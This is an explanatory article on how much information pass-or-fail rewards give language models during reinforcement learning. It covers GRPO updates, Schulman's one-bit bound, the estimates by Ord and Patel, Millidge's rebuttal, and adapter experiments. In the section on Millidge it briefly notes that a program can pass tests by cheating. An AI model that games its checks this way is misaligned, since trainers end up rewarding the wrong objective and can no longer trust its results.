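# Richer feedback than a single reward: how much learning agents lose when they are told only a score

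## How an agent learns from a score, and what a bit of feedback is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, which researchers call the agent, attempts a task, receives a score, and changes to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. AI companies now use it to train language models in mathematics, programming and the use of tools, where software can check answers easily. The check usually yields a single number, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The attempt may be many thousands of words long, and the software often produces much more information than the score while checking it. Researchers disagree about how much the agent loses by learning from the score alone.

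Suppose a language model writes a solution to a programming puzzle, and the program crashes on line 73 because it divides by zero. In one training setup, the model receives only a 0, meaning "fail". In another, it receives the type of error, the line number, and the input that triggered it, as a human programmer would. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses this crash as its example of rich feedback, meaning feedback that contains more than a score. A 0 could mean a crash, a wrong algorithm, or a program that runs out of memory. The error message rules out most of these possibilities and leaves far less to search, although the bad value on line 73 may come from a mistake on line 20.

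A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe this process in the terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which is added to the text. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Here it is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. An episode, or attempt, runs from the first token until the model stops or reaches its length limit. The reward is the number that scores the episode, and in their experiments it was 1 if the text contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A reward that depends only on the final result, as this one does, is called an outcome reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,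 notes that many implementations treat the whole completed text as one action, which is a fair description when the reward is an outcome reward.

### One update, step by step

The usual training method is the policy gradient. Lambert reduces it to a product of two things:

change in the model ∝ A × ∇ log π(token | text so far)

The first factor, A, is a number for how good the choice of token turned out to be. The second factor is the direction in which to adjust the model's internal numbers to make that token more likely at this point in the text. The update makes the token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The model can compute the second factor without any feedback, so the checker can affect the update only through A.

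The raw reward could serve as A, but the updates would be very noisy. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect, and call the difference the advantage. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action: the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to one, so equal pushes on all of them cancel. The older way to get a baseline was to train a second network, about as large as the first, to predict rewards. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network and used the average score of several attempts at the same question. They named the method Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call it the workhorse of current training on checkable tasks. One round goes like this:

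1. Sample a group of attempts at one task from the current model, commonly 8 or 16 (Shao and colleagues used 64), and record the probability the model gave to each token it chose.
2. Run the checker on every attempt to get its reward.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward. The result is that attempt's advantage.
4. Raise or lower the probability of every token in an attempt in proportion to that attempt's advantage, using the same number for all its tokens.
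5. Cap the change. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of such training runs, gives the typical limit as about 20% either way, relative to the probabilities recorded in the first step.

Then the updated model produces the next group of attempts.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the programming puzzle, and one passes while three fail. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25, so the passing program gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failing program gets −0.25. Training reinforces every token of the passing program with the same weight, including its comments and any clumsy lines that did no harm. In the program that crashed on line 73, the faulty division gets −0.25, and so do the 72 lines before it, most of which may have been fine.

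This method is crude for a single attempt, but less so across many. If all four programs open with the same ten lines, those lines receive 0.75 once and −0.25 three times, which sums to zero, so the update makes them neither more nor less likely. Over many groups, programs containing a harmless line pass about as often as the others, so the line's positive and negative updates roughly cancel, while a faulty line appears mostly in programs that fail. The agent can therefore eventually locate the mistake from scores alone, but it needs statistics from many attempts, whereas the error message contained the line number after one.

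If all four programs fail, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the update changes nothing. The same happens if all four pass, because each reward then equals the average of 1. If the model's pass rate (its probability of succeeding at the task) is p, and the attempts are independent, a group of G attempts is unanimous (all pass or all fail) with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a pass rate of 25% and four attempts, that is 32%. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. Verma describes nearly stopping a training run on competition mathematics because 70% of its steps showed zero reward and zero loss. In those steps every attempt had failed, but the model was learning steadily from the rest.

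GRPO as Shao and colleagues first published it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would turn 0.75 and −0.25 into 1.73 and −0.58. Liu and colleagues argue for dropping this step because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Hübotter and colleagues also use the plain difference. A variant leaves an attempt's own score out of its average, but Murphy (2024) shows in *Reinforcement Learning* that this only multiplies every advantage by a constant, which is 4/3 for a group of four. Bay and Yearick's algebra shows that, with the plain difference, the whole update for one task is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction points from the average failing attempt towards the average passing one. The number depends only on how many attempts passed, and is 3/16 for one pass in four,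 1/4 for two, and 0 for none or all. The checker therefore affects the update only by sorting the attempts into passes and failures.

### Late, sparse and narrow rewards

Critics of outcome rewards often call them "sparse", by which they can mean at least three things. A reward is late if it comes only at the end of the episode. It is sparse, in the sense used from here on, if almost everything the agent tries earns the same reward. It is narrow if it is a single number. A pass-or-fail verdict on a very hard programming puzzle is all three, which is probably why people confuse them.

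Lateness and sparsity are separate properties of a reward. In chess between equal players, the result arrives only after the last move, but wins and losses are both common, so the reward is late without being sparse. When an agent guesses a four-digit PIN, the reward is immediate but sparse, because 9,999 of the 10,000 possible guesses are wrong. A video game that updates the player's points every second gives a reward that is neither late nor sparse, but it is still one number. According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the literature often confounds sparse with delayed rewards, although an action with a delayed effect may produce that effect very often.

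Each richer kind of feedback mends some of these faults and leaves others. For the crashed program:

| What the agent receives | Late? | Sparse, if the puzzle is hard? | Narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of the tests passed | Yes | Less so | Yes |
| A grade for each step | No | Less so | One number per step |
| Error message with line number | Yes | Less so | No |

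Scoring a program by the share of tests it passes is the easiest fix on the list. Two failing programs can then get different scores, so fewer groups have identical scores and more updates change the agent. Verma recommends graded scores for this reason, but warns that they give the agent more ways to raise its score without solving more tasks. A program that passes 6 of 10 tests still gets one number for all its tokens. An experiment in which partial credit beats pass-or-fail is therefore evidence against sparse rewards, but not evidence that agents learn more from words than from numbers.

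*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) compares how much sparse and late rewards slow learning, but does not cover narrow ones. Its "spatial" sparsity corresponds roughly to sparse rewards here, and its "temporal" sparsity to late ones. When both were present, spatial sparsity was the main bottleneck, and small differences in where the agent started could produce exponentially large differences in learning time. Temporal sparsity had a milder effect, with agents first learning to reach the target and only later improving the route.

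Counting how often the reward is non-zero doesn't measure any of this well. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam and colleagues (2021) point out that a sparse reward can be made non-zero at every step without making the problem easier. For example, adding 1 to the reward at every step of a fixed-length task gives the agent a number at each step but doesn't help it distinguish good behaviour from bad. They propose using information theory to describe the difficulty instead.

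### Bits, entropy and mutual information

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Less likely outcomes carry more: an outcome with probability q yields −log₂ q bits. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, seeing heads yields about 0.014 bits and seeing tails about 6.6 bits. Tails is so rare, though, that the average is only 0.08 bits per toss. That average is the entropy of the toss. For any outcome that is "yes" with probability p, the formula is

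H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information per outcome peaks at 1 bit when p is one half and falls to 0 when the outcome is certain. For the programming puzzle with a pass rate of 25%, a pass gives 2 bits and a fail gives about 0.4, for an average of 0.81 bits per attempt. At a pass rate of 1%, the average is 0.08 bits, the same as for the lopsided coin.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a signal is, which is not the same as how useful it is. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a friend reports the result. If the friend is always right, the report is worth 1 bit about the coin. If the friend gets it wrong one time in ten, at random, the report is worth about 0.53 bits. If the friend ignores the coin and tosses another one to decide what to report, it is worth nothing. In all of these cases the report itself is an even split between "heads" and "tails",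 with an entropy of exactly 1 bit. What changes is the mutual information between report and coin, the number of bits that observing one yields, on average, about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The mutual information between X and Y is the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing Y. It can't exceed the entropy of X or of Y, so a pass-or-fail reward can provide at most one bit about anything, however well the checker works.

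A long message can contain little useful information. For example, a crash report may include a long memory address that changes at random from run to run. The address has high entropy but almost no mutual information with the mistake in the code. The line number is much shorter but far more useful for finding the mistake. Anyone measuring feedback in bits therefore has to specify what those bits are about.

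The KL divergence comes up whenever a model learns from another model's judgments. It measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)), summed over all outcomes i. It is zero when the two are equal, and otherwise it usually depends on their order. If p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, the divergence is 2.3 bits, but swapping them gives 0.9 bits.

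Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher, usually by reducing a KL divergence at every token. In the on-policy form, the student generates the attempt and the teacher scores each token of it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to having a chess coach who grades every move from "blunder" to "brilliant", and compares ordinary reinforcement learning to playing without a coach and finding out only who won.

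### The dispute

Schulman, in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, estimates that policy-gradient methods learn roughly one bit per episode. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model early in its initial training on text can gain up to 16 bits from a single token. Hübotter and colleagues call the score an information bottleneck and want the agent to learn from the error message too.

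Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, agrees that a reward carries few bits but argues that this is less of a problem than it seems. Language models often improve markedly within as few as ten steps of reinforcement learning, which would be very odd if the feedback were close to worthless. His explanation is that the bits in a reward are all about success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is about something else. Schulman allows that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy-gradient algorithms. An agent that also learned to predict its observations could extract more from the same episode, in which case the limit would come from the update rule at least as much as from the score.

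## The case that one score per attempt teaches very little

The complaint predates the training of language models on checkable tasks. LeCun (2017), then at Facebook's AI laboratory, compared machine learning to a cake. The sponge was learning to predict any part of the input from the rest, which he estimated gave millions of bits per sample, though he warned that these were unreliable. The icing was learning from labelled examples, which gave 10 to 10,000 bits. The cherry was reinforcement learning, which gave "a few bits for some samples". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was harsher in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He objected that training reinforces even the wrong turns in a successful attempt, and called the method "sucking supervision through a straw".

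That autumn John Schulman, the philosopher Toby Ord and Patel each tried to work out how little information a single score carries. Schulman calculated an upper limit on the information in one update. Patel compared learning from a pass-or-fail verdict with learning from the right answer, and Ord estimated the difference between them per unit of computing.

### At most about one bit per episode

Schulman's argument, published by the AI company Thinking Machines, concerns the reward function R, the rule that decides which attempts score well. The model doesn't know R, and training is supposed to teach it. The update from one episode is

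G = S × A

where S is the direction that would make the whole attempt more likely (the gradient of its log probability) and A is the advantage. The question is how many bits G contains about R, given the history, meaning the current policy and all the training so far. The derivation has four steps:

1. The model writes its attempt before anyone scores it. S depends only on the attempt and the current model, so it contains no information about R beyond what the history already held: I(S; R | history) = 0.
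2. Anyone who has S and A can multiply them to get G, and processing data can't add information about where the data came from. This rule is the data processing inequality, and it gives I(G; R | history) ≤ I((S, A); R | history).
3. The information in the pair equals the information in S, which is zero, plus whatever A adds for someone who already has S. That leaves I(A; R | S, history).
4. A variable can't yield more information than its own entropy, so the total is at most H(A).

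If the advantage can take B different values, its entropy is at most log₂ B. A pass-or-fail reward with a fixed baseline gives only two values, so the entropy is at most one bit. This limit does not depend on the size of the model.

Researchers argued online about whether G, a list of billions of numbers, must contain more than one bit. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that works through the proof, concludes that it needn't. Once the model has written its attempt, there are only two possible updates, one for a pass and one for a fail. The billions of numbers in each depend on what the model wrote, so the verdict only determines which update is used.

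In the post's toy task, the agent must guess a secret symbol. With eight equally likely symbols, it needs 3 bits of information to identify the right one. A correct guess, which happens one time in eight, supplies all 3 bits, while a wrong guess rules out one symbol and supplies 0.19 bits. The average is 0.54 bits per guess, well under the ceiling.

If K attempts at the same problem give different answers and only one answer can be right, there are K + 1 possible outcomes, since either one of the attempts is right or none is. Their scores therefore carry at most log₂(K + 1) bits in total. For 32 such attempts at a maths problem, the limit is about 5 bits, rather than one bit per attempt. This tighter limit doesn't apply to programming puzzles, because many different programs can pass.

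The proof relies mostly on step 1, which fails when the agent learns something about R during the episode. An agent that runs a half-finished program against the tests sees some of the results and writes its next lines in response, so S depends on the tests. The proof therefore fits a model that answers in one go better than it fits an agent with tools, although a policy gradient may make poor use of the extra information. The bound also covers only information about the reward function. An agent that reads files and error messages can learn plenty about the world without learning anything about R, which is why Schulman is cautious about applying the limit beyond policy gradients.

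And it is a ceiling. A model that never earns any reward gains 0 bits, however many episodes it completes.

### How many bits a training run supplies

The bound holds for each episode given everything before it, so the limits for separate episodes can be added up. In one of Schulman's experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. At one bit per attempt, that comes to about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The tighter limit for problems with a single right answer would cut the total to about 50,000 bits.

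Schulman does the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. That makes 5.3 million episodes and, on his count, at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. Over the run, the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The true ceiling is slightly higher, because DeepSeek rewarded correct formatting as well as correct answers. If both rewards are pass or fail, their sum has three possible values and can carry up to 1.58 bits per episode. The formatting reward should add almost nothing once the model formats its answers reliably.

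Schulman wanted these numbers for a practical reason to do with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary training adjusts all of a model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour. LoRA freezes them and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers. A rank-1 adapter trains only 8,192 numbers, a column of 4,096 and a row of 4,096. It multiplies the two to fill a table of the same size and adds the result to the frozen table. A rank-8 adapter has eight such pairs.

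For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, a rank-1 adapter on every table has about 3 million parameters. Schulman cites earlier research which found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the adapter could hold 6 million bits, nearly 19 times the 320,000 that the maths run could supply, so he predicted that the smallest adapter would learn as well as full training. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) has since measured 3.95 bits per parameter for full training. Adapters might store less than full models do, but this one would need to store only about a tenth of a bit per parameter to hold 320,000 bits.

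A rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise, when the team trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems. They tried many learning rates (step sizes) for each set-up, so that a badly chosen one couldn't explain a difference. They avoided Qwen models for this test because those had already seen training data that improved their mathematics. In a larger experiment with a Qwen model on harder problems, adapters of different sizes and full training improved almost identically. In supervised training on example answers, however, the low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, as one would expect if they had run out of capacity.

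*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a separate experiment in which adapters matched or slightly beat full training when a model learned from human preferences. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained adapters to copy models that had already been through reinforcement learning. With only 100 problems to learn from, adapters with less than 0.5% of the original model's parameters matched the accuracy of those models on two maths tests, for all four pairs of models tried.

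The most extreme result comes from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), which fixed a set of random directions in advance and trained only how far to move along each. Training these 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on grade-school maths problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. The reinforcement learning run made three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, so its 90,000 attempts provided at most 90,000 bits of feedback. But everything the model learned is stored in the 13 numbers, which occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

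It is less clear how much the model learned. In a second set-up, with different training problems and a different prompt, the same model scored 88.2% on the grade-school problems before training and only 91.8% after 13 numbers were trained. Much of the jump from 76% may therefore have come from learning how to present an answer. The gains on harder problems are more persuasive. Across six maths benchmarks, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers trained, compared with 55.2% with full training.

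The adapter results are weaker evidence for the bit count than they look, because they are consistent with ten bits per episode as well as one. A better test would supply more information per attempt and see whether a larger adapter becomes necessary. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford student project from 2026, tried this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, giving rewards for the result, for each step, or for each token. If the bits in the reward determined the adapter size, the denser rewards should have needed higher ranks, but they didn't. With a reward on every token, a rank-1 adapter scored 42.7% and full training scored 42.0%. With outcome rewards, the scores were 55.0% and 55.3%.

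Gernitis concludes that the difficulty of optimisation, rather than the information in the reward, limits adapters. That may go too far, since the runs were short. Each had 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, so at most 2.5 million token rewards, many of which probably held little information. That may not have been enough to fill even the smallest adapter's capacity. Still, if an adapter works equally well with dense and sparse rewards, its performance doesn't reveal how many bits the sparse ones contained.

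A capacity argument also can't explain why larger adapters sometimes do worse, since extra room for information shouldn't hurt. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained a Qwen model with GRPO, the group-based method, at ranks from 1 to 256. Performance was broadly stable up to rank 64 and collapsed between 64 and 128. The experiment used a single random seed, so the exact threshold may not mean much.

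### What a verdict yields at different pass rates

Patel's argument, from November 2025, concerns how the yield changes as the agent improves. He splits the efficiency of training into two factors:

bits per unit of computing = attempts per unit of computing × bits per attempt

People had mostly complained about the first factor, since generating an attempt of tens of thousands of tokens takes a lot of compute. Patel argued that the second factor is also terrible for most of training.

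His example is a model that has to continue the words "The sky is". Suppose it chooses among 100,000 tokens at random. In supervised training it is shown that the next word was "blue", which it had given a probability of 1 in 100,000, so it gains log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits. In reinforcement learning it guesses "halcyon", is told only that this was wrong, and guesses again. At this pass rate, a right-or-wrong verdict gives 0.00018 bits on average, about 92,000 times less.

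Patel measured the information in the right answer as −log₂ p and in the verdict as the entropy H(p), where p is the pass rate. The last column below uses a corrected formula for the right answer, assuming that the 99,999 other tokens are equally likely.

| Pass rate | Pass-or-fail verdict (bits) | Right answer, Patel's formula (bits) | Right answer, corrected (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
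| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10.0 | 16.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 15.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 9.3 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.014 | 0.25 |

The verdict can't carry more information than the right answer, because anyone who knows the right answer and the agent's guess can work out the verdict. Patel's formula implies that it does once the pass rate exceeds 50%, so the formula can't be correct in that range.

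The mistake is in treating −log₂ p as an average. It is what the agent gains when its guess turns out to be right. At a pass rate of 90%, one guess in ten is wrong, and in those cases the right answer comes as a surprise and yields far more. The proper average is

H(right answer) = H(p) + (1 − p) × H(right answer, given that the guess was wrong)

The first term is the verdict, and the second can't be negative. The second is zero only when a failed guess leaves one alternative, as on a true-or-false question, where a verdict and an answer give the same information. A real model usually narrows the choice to a few plausible words, so the last column exaggerates the gap at high pass rates. The correction still helps Patel's case, because the verdict no longer appears to do better in half of the range.

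The bits also arrive unevenly, which an average doesn't show. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, nearly every attempt yields almost no information, while a rare success yields 16.6 bits. An agent needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of a single success. If attempts are made in groups of 16, only about one group in 6,000 contains a success, and all the others leave the model unchanged. This is why Patel thinks reinforcement learning works only after pre-training (the initial training on text) has raised the pass rate, and why playing against an equal opponent helps. An equal opponent keeps the win rate near one half, where each result provides a full bit.

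He also argued that for most of training, the pass rate is too low for verdicts to teach much. By his reading of the scaling laws, which relate performance to computing, going from a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much computing as going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. This step is less certain, because scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error falls with computing, not how its pass rate rises. If each tenfold cut in the failure rate took the same amount of computing instead, going from 90% to 99% would take as much as going from 0% to 90%, and verdicts would be informative for much more of training.

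The next-word example also makes supervised learning look better than it is, because it has exactly one right answer. Many programs solve the programming puzzle, and seeing one of them doesn't reveal the others. Under some simplifying assumptions, *sft v rl* shows that one correct example of any length yields log₂(1/p) bits about which attempts succeed, where p is the pass rate. That is 2 bits at a pass rate of 25% and about 20 bits at one in a million.

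Schulman had written that supervised learning arguably provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, and that reinforcement learning therefore absorbs about 1,000 times less per token. He was counting the information needed to reproduce a whole solution. At the typical 1 bit per token, reproducing a 10,000-token solution word for word might take 10,000 bits, but at a pass rate of one in a million, only 20 of those bits concern what makes a solution pass. Counting only those bits, a demonstration still provides more information than a pass-or-fail verdict when success is rare, but the difference is tens of bits rather than thousands. Someone also has to supply the demonstration, and a trainer who finds one by sampling a million attempts gets only 20 bits from all that sampling.

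The post also records a related point from the researcher Rishabh Agarwal, that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. The plain policy gradient hardly distinguishes the two. With an accurate baseline, the advantage of a success is 1 − p, where p is the probability of success, so the common solution gets 0.9 and the rare one 0.999999. Yet the common success carries 3.3 bits of information and the rare one 20, so some of the loss comes from the update rule rather than the score.

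### Bits per unit of computing

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord combines the two factors and estimates that moving from pre-training to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per unit of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

For pre-training he assumes about 3 bits per token. The maximum of 16 bits applies only at the start, falling to 11 once the model has learned how common each token is, and for most of training the next token is fairly predictable. For reinforcement learning he assumes one bit per attempt. He takes attempts at reasoning problems to be at least 10,000 tokens long, based on DeepSeek's published figures of 12,000 to 23,000 for competition mathematics. At 10,000 tokens, one bit per attempt is 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pre-training. For long software tasks he guesses a million tokens per attempt,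 which raises the ratio to about 3 million. He notes that one bit is generous, because an attempt yields that much only when the pass rate is 50%.

Ord assumes that processing a token takes the same compute in either kind of training. Millidge adds in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* that generating text one token at a time uses the hardware less efficiently than reading existing text, so the true ratio is worse than Ord's assumption implies. Millidge still thinks the few bits in a reward are the ones that matter.

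Ord checks his figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4's storage capacity, assuming a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens and about 30 bits per parameter. But 30 bits is roughly the space a parameter takes up in a file. The measurements cited above of what networks actually remember range from 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate GPT-4 could have kept only 0.2 to 0.4 bits per token, so the check doesn't support his figure. If reinforcement learning retained every bit of feedback, the gap in information retained would be a factor of 2,000 to 4,000 for attempts of 10,000 tokens, not 30,000. It probably doesn't retain every bit, judging by the 208 bits that Morris and colleagues needed.

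Both of Ord's figures are upper limits on how much a model can learn. Scoring partial success would raise the limit for a reward. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. He also grants that much of the text on the internet is of little value, while information about whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task.

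Ord still had to explain why reinforcement learning had worked despite the shortage of bits. His best guess was that the shortage limits how broadly a model improves, rather than how good it can get at a particular task. DeepMind's earlier game-playing agents became superhuman at the games they trained on, but training on one video game usually made it harder to learn another, and an agent that could beat anyone at Go couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pre-training, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose. Ord therefore expected models trained mainly by reinforcement to improve a great deal on the tasks their developers picked and to gain fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. The bit count doesn't prove this hypothesis, because Schulman's bound doesn't determine how widely one bit's worth of change will affect a model's abilities.

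In a separate essay, Ord argued that the returns from reinforcement learning were already poor. He estimated that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computing on its answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) found Ord's framing useful but called the data on reinforcement learning limited.

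A constant shortage of bits can't by itself explain a pattern in which each further tenfold increase in computing yields a smaller gain than the last. It would raise the computing needed for every gain by the same factor. For the gains to shrink this way, the bits per unit of computing have to keep falling, as they would if attempts got longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer as it trained. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, 100 times the computing yields only about 10 times as many scores.

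## The case that a few bits are enough if they are the right ones

The AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out in July 2026 that a few steps of reinforcement learning can change a language model a lot, although these bit counts imply that they should hardly change it. Models often go from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly within a few hundred to a few thousand steps. Strong gains can appear within ten steps, whereas ten steps of pre-training achieve almost nothing. Millidge had at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, and wanted to know why its predictions were so far off.

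Part of the puzzle comes from counting steps instead of attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 512 attempts per step, so at one bit per attempt, ten steps could supply up to 5,120 bits. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the model still has to learn.

### Many bits about the wrong thing

Millidge argues that most of the bits in next-word training are irrelevant to a goal such as writing programs that pass. In a solution to the programming puzzle, a variable name may take as many bits to predict as the line that prevents the crash, but only the line affects whether the program passes. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, but all of it is about that outcome.

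He compares this to what happens when developers cut the learning rate late in pre-training. Before the cut, noise hides the useful part of each update, so the parameters wander and the error stops falling. Smaller updates average out some of the noise, and the error drops within hundreds or thousands of steps. He argues that reinforcement learning also improves the ratio of signal to noise, but for one kind of task instead of for all text. That would explain why the gains are fast and narrow.

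The argument's weak point is that even a verdict containing only relevant information can produce an update that is mostly noise. When a program crashes on line 73, the policy gradient also makes the 72 lines before it less likely. Millidge acknowledges that this noise may be large, and that whether it is worse than the noise in next-word training probably depends on the setting. He also assumes that the reward measures what the trainer wants. If a program can pass the tests by cheating, the verdict is partly about the wrong objective.

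He concedes Patel's point that reinforcement learning works only on a model that already succeeds sometimes, and thinks it couldn't teach a language from scratch. Agents that learned Atari games from nothing needed far more play than a human does. Developers therefore add "mid-training" on text that resembles the target tasks, which raises the model's pass rate and leaves it less to learn from rewards.

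### Choosing among behaviours the model already has

Picking one behaviour out of a million equally likely ones takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Similarly, a lock with 20 switches has 1,048,576 possible settings, but twenty yes-or-no answers, one per switch, are enough to open it. If a language model can already produce the right behaviour, 5,120 bits could be plenty to pick it out.

An agent with only a pass-or-fail reward doesn't get answers to such well-chosen questions, though. Suppose it tries settings at random and learns only whether the lock opened. The attempt that opens it yields 20 bits, but the average is 0.00002 bits per attempt because only about one attempt in a million succeeds. At 512 attempts per step, the agent would need roughly 2,000 steps to expect one success.

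The same method works well at a pass rate of one in ten. Each score then provides 0.47 bits of information on average, and 81% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. The model also has to change only a little. A model that produced only the current model's successes, in the same relative proportions, would have a KL divergence of exactly log₂(1/p) bits from the current model, where p is the pass rate. At one in ten, that is 3.3 bits, however long the attempts are.

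In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on counting puzzles and found this pattern. In a typical puzzle, the model has to filter and transform a range of whole numbers in several steps to reach a single integer answer. Before training, 42.5% of single attempts succeeded, but the model solved 98% of a sample of 100 problems at least once in 64 attempts. GRPO raised the single-attempt success rate to between 70% and 77%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at about 96%. Training had made occasional successes more reliable, as the selection argument predicts. But because the model started at 98%, the test left almost no room for it to learn to solve new problems.

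Chaudhry also ran a control in which a fair coin decided the reward. The coin has one bit of entropy per attempt, the maximum for a pass-or-fail verdict, but gives no information about the right answer. Training on it lowered test accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7%, whereas training on real verdicts raised it to 78.7%. Rewarding any final answer, right or wrong, gave 63.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large, and they support Millidge's view that the content of the bits matters more than their number.

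### Training on the model's own successes

Millidge's main evidence is a comparison with supervised training, in which a trainer collects a model's successful attempts and trains the model to predict every token of them. If the number of bits were what mattered, this should easily beat a policy gradient, because every token contributes to the error. He says it does worse in practice, even when repeated. Since the data can be the same in both cases, he concludes that the objective makes the difference.

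Chaudhry's main experiment tested this. Both methods used the same problems and the same checker, and on two sets of 100 problems, each method had 19,200 attempts. GRPO generated its attempts over 300 steps, always from the current model. The supervised method took all of its attempts from the untrained model, kept the correct ones, and trained on them for several passes. Chaudhry tried nine configurations of the supervised method on each set and only one of GRPO, so that poor tuning couldn't explain a win for GRPO. GRPO still did better, by 8.4 percentage points on easy problems and 9.2 on a mixture. On a third set, which contained problems the model sometimes solved, it did better by 10.9 points, although it also had more attempts there. The supervised method hardly improved on the untrained model.

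This test supported Millidge's observation, but his explanation conflicts with a mathematical result. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that training on one's own successes and a policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 give updates in the same direction. With those rewards and no baseline, each success makes its own tokens more likely and each failure contributes nothing, just as in supervised training on the successes. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. On fresh attempts, the two methods therefore push the model in the same direction on average, so the objective can't explain the difference between them.

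Stale data is a more likely cause. Morris and colleagues, who trained a model by adjusting only 13 numbers, argue that fresh sampling separates signal from noise. Over many new attempts, the updates that favor an irrelevant detail, such as a variable name, cancel out, while the updates that favor the causes of success add up. When a trainer makes several passes over a fixed set of old successes, the irrelevant updates no longer cancel, and the model learns the variable names too.

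If so, refreshing the attempts more often should close the gap. When Chaudhry resampled over three rounds, the supervised method recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, about 30%. That gain is only a little larger than the 2.3 points that scores could shift when the same model was tested on a different machine. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, resampled at every iteration and drew on about 860,000 maths problems. Their best success-only method averaged 56.1% on three maths tests, against 56.3% for GRPO. With a smaller Llama model, the scores were 27.6% and 28.4%. The success-only method learned faster for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but its answers lost variety and GRPO later overtook it.

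Chaudhry's supervised data also leaned heavily towards easy problems. Hard problems made up a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 successes, because the untrained model rarely solved them. About 85% of GRPO's gain on that set came from hard problems. Capping the number of successes per problem might have helped the supervised method.

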